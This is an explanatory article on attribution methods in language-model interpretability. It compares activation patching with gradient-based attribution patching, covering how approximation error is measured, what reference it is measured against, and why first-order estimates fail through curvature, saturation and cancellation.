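# Approximation error as a measure for comparing attribution methods in large language models

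## What does an attribution method estimate?

A large language model takes a piece of text and uses billions of arithmetic operations to compute a score for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer those operations, and much of their work begins by asking how much each internal part of the model contributed to a given output. Attribution methods estimate each part's contribution as a number.

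A researcher can measure how one part of a model affects its output by altering that part, running the model again and recording how the output changes. With millions of parts, this takes too long, so many methods estimate the effects from a few runs instead. Approximation error is the gap between that estimate and the result of the direct test. It is an obvious measure for comparing methods, but it is less clear what else we can conclude from a small gap, partly because "approximation error" can refer to quite different gaps.

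Attribution methods can target a model's input tokens, its training data or its internal components. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats these as versions of one problem and argues that researchers use the same techniques for all three: perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. If a model continues "The parents" with "are", one can ask how much the word "parents" mattered, which training documents contributed to this behavior, or which parts of the network produced the plural verb in this case. The discussion here mainly concerns internal components.

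### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the running total at each token position, which is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The stream is a communication channel between layers and does no processing itself. A layer can influence a later layer only by adding something to the stream that the later layer then takes as input.

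A layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network). Each head takes information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that heads have access to the current position and all earlier ones, while the MLP has access only to the current position. So in "The parents", nothing the model computes at "The" can depend on "parents", because that word comes later.

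Inside the MLP, the model multiplies the incoming vector by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve the word "neuron" for a single value just after the nonlinear function. If n₁, n₂ and so on are the neuron activations, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the corresponding rows of the second matrix, then

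MLP output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Each neuron thus has its own fixed direction w, and its activation sets how much of that direction the MLP adds to the stream.

Neurons are easily confused with the coordinates of the MLP output, but the difference matters a lot for the later comparisons. The output is the sum of all the neurons' contributions, so each of its coordinates mixes them. It has as many coordinates as the residual stream, typically about a quarter of the number of neurons. Rotating the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Neurons can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This gives some reason to expect a single neuron to mean something, but doesn't guarantee it. Arora, Wu and colleagues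 (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier work compared learned features with MLP outputs but not with neurons.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

### Choosing a number to explain

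An attribution method attributes a single number, called the output metric. The running example is a pair of prompts from the subject-verb agreement benchmark that Arora and colleagues use. The correct verb is "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". The output metric M is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". M is positive when the model favours the plural verb and negative when it favours the singular.

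Researchers like such logit differences for two reasons. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log probabilities, because the normalising term in softmax cancels. Taking the difference also removes influences that don't affect the choice between the two tokens, as Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains for a similar task. For example, a neuron that makes every verb more likely after a noun raises the logits of "are" and "is" equally and leaves M unchanged.

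The final residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so one can multiply each component's output by the unembedding columns for "are" and "is" to see what it adds to M. Ferrando and colleagues describe this as direct logit attribution. It takes little compute, but it measures only a component's direct effect on the logits. A neuron in an early layer may add almost nothing to either logit and still change what a dozen later heads do. Measuring such indirect effects as well requires intervening on the model.

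### Activation patching

Activation patching is the standard intervention. On the example pair it goes as follows.

1. Run the model on "The parent" and store the activation of every component.
2. Run it on "The parents" and record M.
3. Run it on "The parents" again, but when the computation reaches one chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored value from "The parent". Let all later layers recompute from there, and record M again.

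The measured effect of the component is the change in M between the second run and the third. For example, suppose M is 3.0 on "The parents", and a certain neuron at the noun has an activation of 2.0 on "The parents" but 0.5 on "The parent". If overwriting the neuron's activation with 0.5 lowers M to 1.8, the measured effect is −1.2, which means that the singular value reduced the plural verb's lead by 1.2 logits.

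The effect of a patch is always defined for a pair of prompts. Here both prompts consist of "The" and a noun, and both need a verb next. The computation that predicts a verb is much the same in both runs, so the patch doesn't change it. Nanda regards this as the main attraction of the technique, because it isolates one detail out of the many things a model computes on any text. However, it also means that the experiment can't show how the model predicts that a verb comes next.

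The measured effect also depends on the direction of the patch. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, overwrite activations on the prompt that shows the behaviour with values from a reference prompt, as in the steps above. Nanda proposes the reverse, putting values from "The parents" into the run on "The parent". Suppose that two neurons both encode the plural and that either is enough for the later layers. Overwriting one of them in the run on "The parents" changes almost nothing, because the other still carries the plural. Putting the plural value of just one into the run on "The parent" may be enough to make the verb plural. Nanda therefore treats the first kind of patch as a test of whether a component is necessary and the second as a test of whether it is sufficient.

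Activation patching requires repeating the third step for every component, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of components multiplied by the number of prompt pairs. The same neuron at different token positions usually counts as several components, which makes the number of runs impractical for large models. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons-at-positions in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Each would need its own forward pass, a complete run of the model from text to logits.

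### Attribution patching

Nanda's method, which grew out of an unfinished project at Anthropic, estimates all the effects together instead of measuring each in a separate run. He named it attribution patching, which is easily confused with activation patching. It treats a patch as a small local change. If M were a linear function of a neuron's activation, we could calculate the effect of moving the activation from 2.0 to 0.5 from the slope and the size of the change, without rerunning the model.

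Backpropagation works backwards from one number at the output and computes gradients, which measure how sensitive that number is to each value that went into it. Training uses the gradients for the model's weights, while attribution patching keeps the weights and the prompt fixed and uses the gradients for the activations. One backward pass gives these for every neuron and attention head.

The procedure takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass on the prompt that receives the patch. The estimated effect of each component is the difference between its two stored activations multiplied by the gradient. In the running example, the neuron's activation changes by 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5. If the gradient of M with respect to that neuron is 0.6, the estimated effect is 0.6 × (−1.5) = −0.9. The measured effect was −1.2, so the estimate is a quarter too small in magnitude.

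Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, state these quantities in general form. Write a for the component's activation on the prompt that receives the patch, a + δ for its activation on the other prompt, and M(·) for the output metric as a function of that activation, with the rest of the input held fixed. Then:

- measured effect: Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)
- estimated effect: Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ
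- approximation error: E = Δ − Δ̂

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient of M at a. For a neuron, the dot in the second line is ordinary multiplication. For an attention head, whose output is a vector, it means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. In the example, E = −1.2 − (−0.9) = −0.3. Keeping the sign of E shows whether the estimate was above or below the measured effect.

Nanda calculates that patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, would take about 30,000 times as much computation as the estimate does. The mathematics already existed, and Kramár and colleagues credit the same first-order expansion to papers from 2016 and 2017 as well as to Nanda. Nanda's contribution was to use it as a stand-in for activation patching on language models and to describe its limits.

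Nanda tested attribution patching on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The estimates tracked the measured effects well for the outputs of attention heads and for most whole layers. They were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, where a patch replaces a large share of the model's internal state. He recommended using the method to generate hypotheses, ranking the components by estimated effect and then checking the highest-ranked ones with activation patching. An estimate that is too high does little harm because the check will expose it, but one that is wrongly near zero is worse because nobody will check that component.

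Because the method is linear, its estimate for a whole MLP output is exactly the sum of its estimates for the neurons, and the same holds for the heads in one attention layer. Estimates don't add up this way across layers, because a later head's activation already depends on the earlier one's. Measured effects may not add up either. For example, each of the two redundant plural neurons has a measured effect of nearly zero, but overwriting both could change the verb's number.

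### Ablation, circuits and learned features

Ablation means overwriting a component's activation to remove the information in it. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the activation from another input. In the last case, ablation is the same as activation patching. Zero is the crudest choice, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that it can push the model into states it never enters on real text.

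A circuit is a small set of components, sometimes including the connections between them, that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. They commonly find one by ranking components by attribution score and keeping the top-ranked ones. They then test it by ablating everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to describe in words. To address this, some researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that expresses a vector of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. They hope each feature represents one recognisable thing, such as a plural subject.

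A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and approximates the layer's output using a few active features, so researchers can replace the MLP with it. A cross-layer transcoder does the same but also adds its output to several later layers.

### Three different errors

"Approximation error" can mean at least three things, and a method that scores well on one may not score well on another.

The quantity E above is the error in the estimated effect of one component, with the rest of the model intact. If a neuron's measured effect on M is −1.2 and attribution patching estimates it at −0.9, the error is −0.3. Researchers who compare attribution methods by approximation error usually mean this error, averaged in some way over many components and prompts.

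The error in a selected circuit's output reflects the combined effect of many components. Suppose a researcher keeps 200 neurons, sets all the others to their averages, and finds that M on "The parents" is 2.1, compared with 3.0 in the full model, an error of 0.9. More accurate estimates of individual effects need not reduce this error. A perfectly accurate method would give each of the two redundant plural neurons an effect of about zero. A researcher who selected neurons by that ranking would discard both, and the circuit would lose the plural information they carry. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) aim to lower the per-component error, but they state that a low per-component error does not imply a faithful circuit.

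A learned replacement introduces error before any attribution is done. If a transcoder replaces one MLP layer and the model runs on "The parents" again, the transcoder's output vector will differ somewhat from the MLP's, and M might be 2.6 instead of 3.0. The difference between the two vectors is the reconstruction error. Even if a researcher then computed the effect of every transcoder feature exactly, the results would only approximate those for the original model, because they describe the altered one. Some researchers include the missing part as an "error term", which keeps the arithmetic right but has no interpretation. Arora and colleagues count this against learned features and in favour of neurons, which are part of the original model and so need no reconstruction.

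## How is the error calculated, and against what reference?

Calculating the approximation error for a single component takes one subtraction. But a model has thousands of components, so researchers comparing two methods have to condense thousands of errors into one statistic, and their choice of statistic can determine which method ranks higher.

### Five components and two methods

Suppose a model has five components with measured effects of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Method A estimates 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, so it greatly underestimates the most important component but is nearly right for the others. Method B estimates 2.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. It is exact for the most important component but reverses the order of the next two.

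| Statistic | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Summed absolute error ÷ summed absolute effects | 25% | 17% |
| Mean absolute error on the five largest effects ÷ range of effects | 9% | 6% |
| Correlation (Pearson) | 0.965 | 0.966 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Recall of the top two | 100% | 50% |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors across all components, ignoring their signs. It is (0.8 + 0.1)/5 = 0.18 for A and (0.3 + 0.3)/5 = 0.12 for B. B is better by this measure, although a researcher who kept B's top two components would keep the wrong second one. Every component counts equally, so if the model had another 95 components with no effect and both methods correctly estimated zero for them, the two figures would fall to 0.009 and 0.006 without either method having improved. The error is also in the units of the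 output metric, so 0.12 may be small on one task and large on another.

Dividing the summed error by the summed effects removes both problems. The effects in the example add up to 3.6, so A's relative error is 0.9/3.6 and B's is 0.6/3.6, however many idle components the model has. A method that estimates zero for everything scores exactly 100%, which is a natural reference point. Zhang and colleagues report this statistic alongside mean absolute error. Relative error still doesn't distinguish a 1% error spread over ten thousand neurons from the same 1% concentrated in one of them.

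Zhang and Wang average the absolute errors on the five components with the largest measured effects, then divide by the range of the measured effects, meaning the largest minus the smallest. The choice of statistic can change the result greatly. For the attention heads of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on prompts that ask for a fact, the median relative error of attribution patching over all heads and prompts is 4.1%. On the five most important heads, the error is 68.7% of the range. Someone who read only the first number would think that attribution patching was nearly exact on this model. However, the top-five statistic ignores every component outside the true top five, so a method could assign a huge effect to a sixth component that has no real effect and still have zero error.

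Correlation ignores scale. A method that doubled every measured effect in the example would have a correlation of 1 and a mean absolute error of 0.72. Large values also dominate the Pearson correlation, so it can't distinguish A from B. Zhang and Wang provide a real case with about 2,500 SAE features at one layer of GPT-2 Small. The attribution-patching estimates already had a correlation of 0.9996 with the measured effects, but a second-order correction still cut the mean absolute error by a factor of about seven.

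Rank correlation compares only the order of the components, and it counts a swap between two negligible components as heavily as a swap between two important ones. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the one with John, Mary and the bag, the same second-order correction barely changed Kendall's rank correlation (0.568 before, 0.567 after) but raised the overlap with the true top ten heads from 80% to 90%.

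Recall of the top k is the share of the k components with the largest measured effects that also appear among the k largest estimates. It closely reflects how researchers use estimates when they keep the top-ranked components and discard the rest. The result depends on k. In the example, only k = 2 separates the methods, since both get the top one and the top three right. Recall also counts a near-tie at the boundary as a full miss and does not account for the sizes of the estimates. Recall and mean absolute error also conflict in practice. In one experiment on Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues used a learned rule to choose which heads to measure exactly. The rule lowered the mean absolute error by 11%, but top-ten recall fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

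I don't think any of these statistics is right for every purpose. A researcher who wants a shortlist needs recall, but claiming that a neuron accounts for half of the plural verb's lead requires accurate effect sizes.

The choice of whether to average over prompts comes before any of them. If a method overestimates a head's effect by 0.3 on one prompt and underestimates it by 0.3 on another, its mean absolute error per prompt is 0.3, but its error for the head's average effect is zero. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging over many prompts often doesn't cancel most of the error, because heads that attribution patching misestimates on some prompts tend to be misestimated on others. When they split their calibration prompts in half, the correlation between the heads' errors in the two halves was between 0.57 and 0.81.

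### The conservation gap

All of these statistics require measured effects, which attribution patching was supposed to make unnecessary. An older check avoids them. It belongs to integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. The method moves the input in small steps along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x and records the gradient at each step. If F is the output, then

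attribution of coordinate i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line)

With infinitely many steps, the attributions add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property called conservation. The conservation gap is the difference between their sum and F(x) − F(x′) when the number of steps is finite. Besides the attributions, calculating it requires only the model's outputs at x and x′, the two ends of the line.

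The number of steps needed to make the error small can differ greatly between models and between layers, as *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) shows. A Siamese encoder runs the same network on two texts and scores their similarity by comparing the two resulting vectors. Möller and colleagues extended integrated gradients to pairs of inputs and checked whether the attributions added up to the score. For one sentence encoder, attributions to the ninth layer were off by about 0.005 after 50 steps, on scores such as 0.82. Attributions to the seventh layer needed 1,000 steps to get within 0.002. For shallower layers, the error had not begun to shrink after 2,500 steps, the most they could run. In an equally deep model built on RoBERTa, the error after 2,500 steps was about 0.01 even for the input layer.

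Möller and colleagues call the resulting attributions provably correct, but the proof covers only the total, and one equation can't determine how to divide that total among many parts. For example, method B's estimates add up to 3.6, the same total as the measured effects, while method A's add up to only 2.7. If the output changed by 3.6 in all, B would have no conservation gap but would still rank the wrong component second.

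Conservation can even conflict with accuracy. The two redundant plural neurons each have a measured effect of 0, but suppose that M falls by 1 when both change to their singular values. Integrated gradients must divide −1 between them, and it assigns −0.5 to each because they are interchangeable. Its conservation gap is then 0, but its approximation error is 0.5 per neuron. Both answers are valid because activation patching changes one neuron while the other stays fixed, whereas integrated gradients changes both together.

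The conservation gap and the approximation error are equal if one integrates over a single component and holds everything else fixed, because the integral then equals the change in M from patching that component alone. Zhang and Wang use this version as a baseline for attention heads. It requires a separate series of gradient computations for every head.

### Infidelity and local approximation

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that covers both kinds of test. Let φ be an explanation that assigns a slope to each coordinate of the input x, and let I be a random perturbation. Then

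infidelity = average over I of ( I · φ − [F(x) − F(x − I)] )²

The first term is the change in output that the explanation predicts for the perturbation, and the bracket is the change that actually occurs. What infidelity measures depends on the distribution of I. If each perturbation moves one randomly chosen component to its value on the other prompt, and φ is the gradient, then the quantity inside the outer brackets is E for that component and infidelity is the mean squared approximation error. Squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total. In the five-component example, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.036, so B's advantage grows from a factor of 1.5 to 3.6.

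If the perturbations change several components at once, infidelity also tests whether the components' effects are additive. The exact activation-patching effects of the two redundant neurons would then score badly, because they predict no change when both neurons switch to their singular values, but M falls by 1.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common attribution methods all fit a simple function, usually a linear one, to the model in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the fit. For plain gradients, the neighbourhood is a vanishingly small region around the input. For integrated gradients, it is the path from the reference input to the input, and for occlusion, it is the set of points where one feature is missing.

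They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem. If no function of the simple kind matches the model everywhere, then an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other. In the running example, a line through the neuron's two measured points has a slope of 0.8 and predicts the effect of the full patch exactly, whereas the gradient of 0.6 underestimates it. For a change of only −0.1, the gradient's prediction of −0.06 is close to the truth, and the line's prediction of −0.08 is about a third too large.

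A ranking of attribution methods by approximation error therefore applies only to the neighbourhood that activation patching uses, which consists of points where a single component has been set to its value on another prompt. This is a sensible place to test methods meant to replace activation patching. The ranking doesn't show which method describes the model best in general, and the theorem rules out any such general ranking unless the model is simple enough to need no explanation.

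### The reference is also a choice

Activation patching can be done in different ways. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, 2023) examined the choice of output metric and of corrupted input. Zhang and Wang cite that study and a 2024 guide by Heimersheim and Nanda for the observation that patching is often roughly linear but sensitive to such choices.

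The error depends heavily on the replacement value. Zhang and Wang computed the error of attribution patching on IOI using either activations from another prompt or zeros as the replacement. For GPT-2 Small, the median error was 4.9% with activations from another prompt and 13.2% with zeros. For Pythia-410M, the corresponding errors were 13.3% and 9.4%. Attribution patching was therefore more accurate on GPT-2 Small when the replacement came from another prompt, but more accurate on Pythia-410M when it was zero.

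Ferrando and colleagues see a risk that zeros push the later layers into unusual states. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, suspect that any value far from an activation's usual one carries the same risk. They overwrote a random half of the attention activations (the values inside attention heads just before the output projection) in Mistral 7B, an open language model that normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 48% with zeros, to 50% with each activation's mean, and to 51% with its most common value, which they call peak ablation. It fell to between 18% and 27% when the replacements were activations from random or machine-generated text.

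So the same activations seem to matter either modestly or enormously. Resampling from random text is harsher than patching from a matched prompt such as "The parent", and overwriting half of all activations is much cruder than patching one component. Still, the comparison suggests that damage from the replacement itself can account for much of a measured effect. An attribution method that accurately predicts such an effect is partly predicting how the model behaves in a state it would never otherwise enter.

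The error also depends on how a component is defined. Zhang and Wang report a median error of 4.3% when they patch neurons in Pythia-410M after the nonlinear function. The error is 35.2% when they patch the same neurons just before it, because the patch then passes through one more nonlinearity.

The choice of output metric affected the error less in their experiments. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, for units patched before the nonlinear function, the error was 33% with the raw logit of the correct token, 39% with a logit difference and 41% with the log probability. The confidence intervals overlap, so these differences may be noise. The metric can still change the measured effects, and therefore the ranking. Suppose only two tokens are possible and a patch lowers the logit difference by 1. If the model was undecided, the probability of the correct token drops from 50% to 27%. If the model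 was already 99% sure, the same patch lowers it to about 97%. Averaging changes in probability over prompts therefore gives most of the weight to prompts on which the model was unsure.

The measured effect of one neuron among 14,336 in a layer is the difference between two almost identical numbers, so rounding can make up a noticeable part of it. Zhang and colleagues ran their models in 32-bit arithmetic and then recomputed the final step, from the last hidden state to the logits, in 64-bit. On IOI with Gemma-2-9B, their correction lowered the error against the 32-bit reference by 17.4% compared with using the same time for extra exact measurements. Against the more precise reference, the advantage of the same estimates was 10.1%. On subject-verb agreement with Qwen3-14B, it shrank from 10.9% to 4.1%. The correction still helped in every setting, but a difference of a few per cent between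 two methods could easily depend on the arithmetic.

### Variation across prompts and settings

Even with all of these decisions fixed, effects vary from prompt to prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation in GPT-2 Small by computing the exact effect of every edge, or connection between components, on every prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the first-order estimate to edges, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

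Méloux and colleagues conclude that the approximation adds noise on top of the natural variation. This is true of the relative spread, the ratio of standard deviation to mean. The absolute spread of the EAP scores was generally smaller than that of the exact scores, but the mean shrank even more, so the ratio rose. This makes averages harder to estimate precisely. If the prompts are independent, the relative uncertainty of an average over n prompts is the ratio divided by √n. An uncertainty of 10% therefore requires 25 prompts at a ratio of 0.5 and 100 at a ratio of 1.

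The variation carries over to the circuits that researchers build from the scores. Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG, a variant that averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. They drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, found a circuit for each, and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.56. For two circuits of 100 edges each, an index of 0.56 means about 72 shared edges. They suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

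Newly generated datasets gave 0.79 and paraphrased prompts 0.80. These averages cover different tasks, since the paraphrased prompts don't include subject-verb agreement, so I would be careful about concluding that the circuits are more robust to rewording than to resampling.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. The task was to find the circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. One configuration of EAP-IG, which summed the scores and used mean values as replacements, found 28 edges. Another, which took the median score and used activations from the corrupted prompt as replacements, found 10. The two circuits shared three edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this low overlap, because the index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit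 had contained the whole smaller one. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of the prompts, so their performance gives no reason to prefer either.

The size of the corruption matters too. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors in GPT-2 Small, the circuit changed with the amount of noise. They treat each noise level as a different experimental question, which seems right to me. Two researchers who use different levels are estimating different effects, so a low approximation error at one level is weak evidence of a low error at the other.

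### A noisier reference: retraining

The reference is harder to establish when researchers attribute a model's behaviour to its training data. Their equivalent of activation patching is to remove some training examples, train the model again and see how its output changes. But training involves randomness, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce different models. The effect of removing one document can easily be too small to distinguish from that variation. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore considers how removing data changes the distribution of outputs over many training runs, instead of the output of one run. Activation patching doesn't have this difficulty because the network is fixed. Repeating a patch on the same prompts gives the same result up to rounding, so one can know the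 reference almost exactly for a given pair of prompts and a given replacement.

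## Why do gradient-based estimates miss the measured effect?

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect from the slope of the output metric at the starting activation, but the patch moves the activation away from that point. If the slope changes along the way, the estimate is wrong. In the running example, the slope is 0.6 at the start but averages 0.8 over the patch. If it changes at a steady rate, it reaches 1.0 by the end.

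### The error as a Taylor expansion

A Taylor expansion separates the effect of this change in slope from everything more complicated. In the notation introduced earlier, Zhang and Wang write the approximation error as

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of M with respect to the component's activation, evaluated at the activation's value before the patch. For a neuron, H is a single number, and the first term, which is quadratic in δ, is ½M″(a)δ². For an attention head with a 64-coordinate output, H has 64 × 64 entries, and δᵀHδ combines them into the curvature of M in the direction of the patch. The remainder Φ covers changes in the curvature. If the slope in the running example changes at a steady rate, M″ is about −0.27, the quadratic term is −0.3 and the remainder is zero.

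A function with a remainder is M(a) = a³, with a = 1 and a patch of size 1.

- The measured effect is 2³ − 1³ = 7.
- The slope at 1 is 3, so the first-order estimate is 3.
- The second derivative at 1 is 6, so the quadratic term is ½ × 6 × 1² = 3 and the second-order estimate is 6.

The error of 4 therefore consists of a quadratic term of 3 and a remainder of 1. Splitting the patch into two half-steps shrinks the remainder. The second-order estimate for the half-step from 1 to 1.5 is 2.25. At 1.5 the slope is 6.75 and the second derivative is 9, so the estimate for the half-step from 1.5 to 2 is 4.5. The two estimates total 6.75, so the remainder falls from 1 to 0.25.

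Zhang and Wang show that, in general, a second-order estimate in K equal steps has an error of at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the patch and L₃ is a limit on how fast the curvature can change along the path. For the cubic, L₃ is 6, and the bound is exactly 1 for one step and 0.25 for two.

The expansion also explains why the estimate is more accurate for small patches. Doubling the size of a patch doubles the first-order estimate but quadruples the quadratic term, so the error doubles relative to the estimate.

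### A score for flagging unreliable estimates

Since the quadratic term doesn't require the measured effect, researchers can use it as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide it by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

Despite its name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. For the cubic, R is 6/(2 × 3) = 1. The actual error relative to the estimate is 4/3, so the score is a quarter too low, because it ignores the remainder. The bound on the remainder limits how far off the score can be. With α = L₃‖δ‖³/(3|δᵀHδ|), and provided that α is below 1,

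(1 − α)R ≤ |E|/|Δ̂| ≤ (1 + α)R

For the cubic, α is 1/3, so the relative error must lie between 2/3 and 4/3, and it falls exactly on the upper limit.

Nobody knows L₃ in advance for a real model, so Zhang and Wang estimated it by computing the curvature at three points along each patch. The resulting bound on the remainder held for 82% of head-and-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The failures don't contradict the theorem, because three points can miss the place where the curvature changes fastest, but they show that a bound computed this way isn't guaranteed to hold.

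The score is a useful but rough filter. For 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had such a large error. The score separated good estimates from bad ones much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches. It also did much better when they excluded the quarter with the smallest measured effects, but a researcher can't do that before measuring the effects.

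In GPT-2 Small, a head that detects repeated names has an average measured effect of 0.765 on the IOI task, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. The head's score of 1.32 is well above the threshold, so it correctly flags the poor estimate, but it doesn't capture the full error. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which closes only about 40% of the gap. The remainder, which was assumed to be smaller than the quadratic term, accounts for the other 60%.

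### Saturation

In what they describe as the first systematic study of attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues looked for the causes of false negatives, which are components with a large measured effect but an estimate near zero. They found two causes, and the first is saturation.

A function is saturated where it is nearly flat. The simplest case is the ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a patch raises the input from −1 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero too. The second derivative at −1 is also zero, so the whole effect is in the remainder. The reverse patch, from 1 to −1, leads to an overestimate instead. The slope at 1 is 1, so the estimated effect is −2, twice the measured effect of −1.

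Many models use GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU that multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Raising the input from −1 to 1 also raises GELU's output by exactly 1. But GELU's slope at −1 is slightly negative, so the first-order estimate of this change is −0.17, which has the wrong sign.

Patching the neuron after the nonlinearity avoids this problem, which is why Kramár and colleagues patch there. The ReLU neuron's activation then goes from 0 to 1, and the estimate no longer depends on the ReLU's slope. The measured effect is the same either way, because setting the nonlinearity's input also fixes its output.

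Attention has a similar problem. A head scores each earlier token by comparing its key vector with the query vector at the current token. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If only one key changes, the weight on its token follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose the score for "parents" is 6 above the level at which it would get half the weight. Its weight is then 99.8%, and a patch that lowers the score by 6 reduces the weight to 50%. The first-order estimate of this drop is 1.5 percentage points instead of 49.8, because the slope at the start is so small.

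AtP*, the improved method that Kramár and colleagues propose, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses a linear approximation only for what comes after it. For a query, the procedure is:

1. Store the keys from the prompt that receives the patch and the query from the other prompt.
2. Compute the attention weights that this combination produces.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of M with respect to that weight, and add the products.

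In the example, this correction changes the estimate from 1.5 points to the correct 49.8. Keys are harder to correct because changing one key alters the attention weights at every later token. A naive calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues reduced this to the square. Correcting all keys and queries together takes less compute than two forward passes.

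The softmax fix was tested on the attention components of Pythia-12B, using a pair of prompts that ask which country Barcelona or Beijing is in. Keys and queries made up many of the false negatives, and the fix accounted for most of the improvement. It doesn't correct for later nonlinearities, so if the drop in attention pushes a later neuron into a flat region of its activation function, the estimate will still be wrong.

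### Cancellation

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output through the residual stream and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 1.0 and its indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −1.0, an 11% error, the estimated total is zero. The absolute error is only 0.1, but the neuron now ranks below components that have almost no effect.

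Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, the other change in AtP*. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, with a small adjustment for the pass that drops the component's own layer. Suppose the neuron is in the first layer of a four-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through the third. Dropping the third layer leaves the direct effect of 1.0, and dropping any other leaves an estimate of zero. GradDrop divides the sum by three, one less than the number of layers, and returns 0.33. This is more than three times the measured effect, but the neuron now ranks high enough for someone to check it with activation patching.

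To test whether cancellation caused the false negatives, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that indirect effects cancel most of the direct one. For the three worst false negatives that GradDrop repaired, the ratios were 12.2, 5.35 and 0. The first two fit the explanation. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between two indirect paths.

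Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts. Zhang and Wang, who had to write their own version of AtP*, describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region changes" under the patch. The original GradDrop instead drops gradients one layer at a time, so their results may not apply to the original AtP*.

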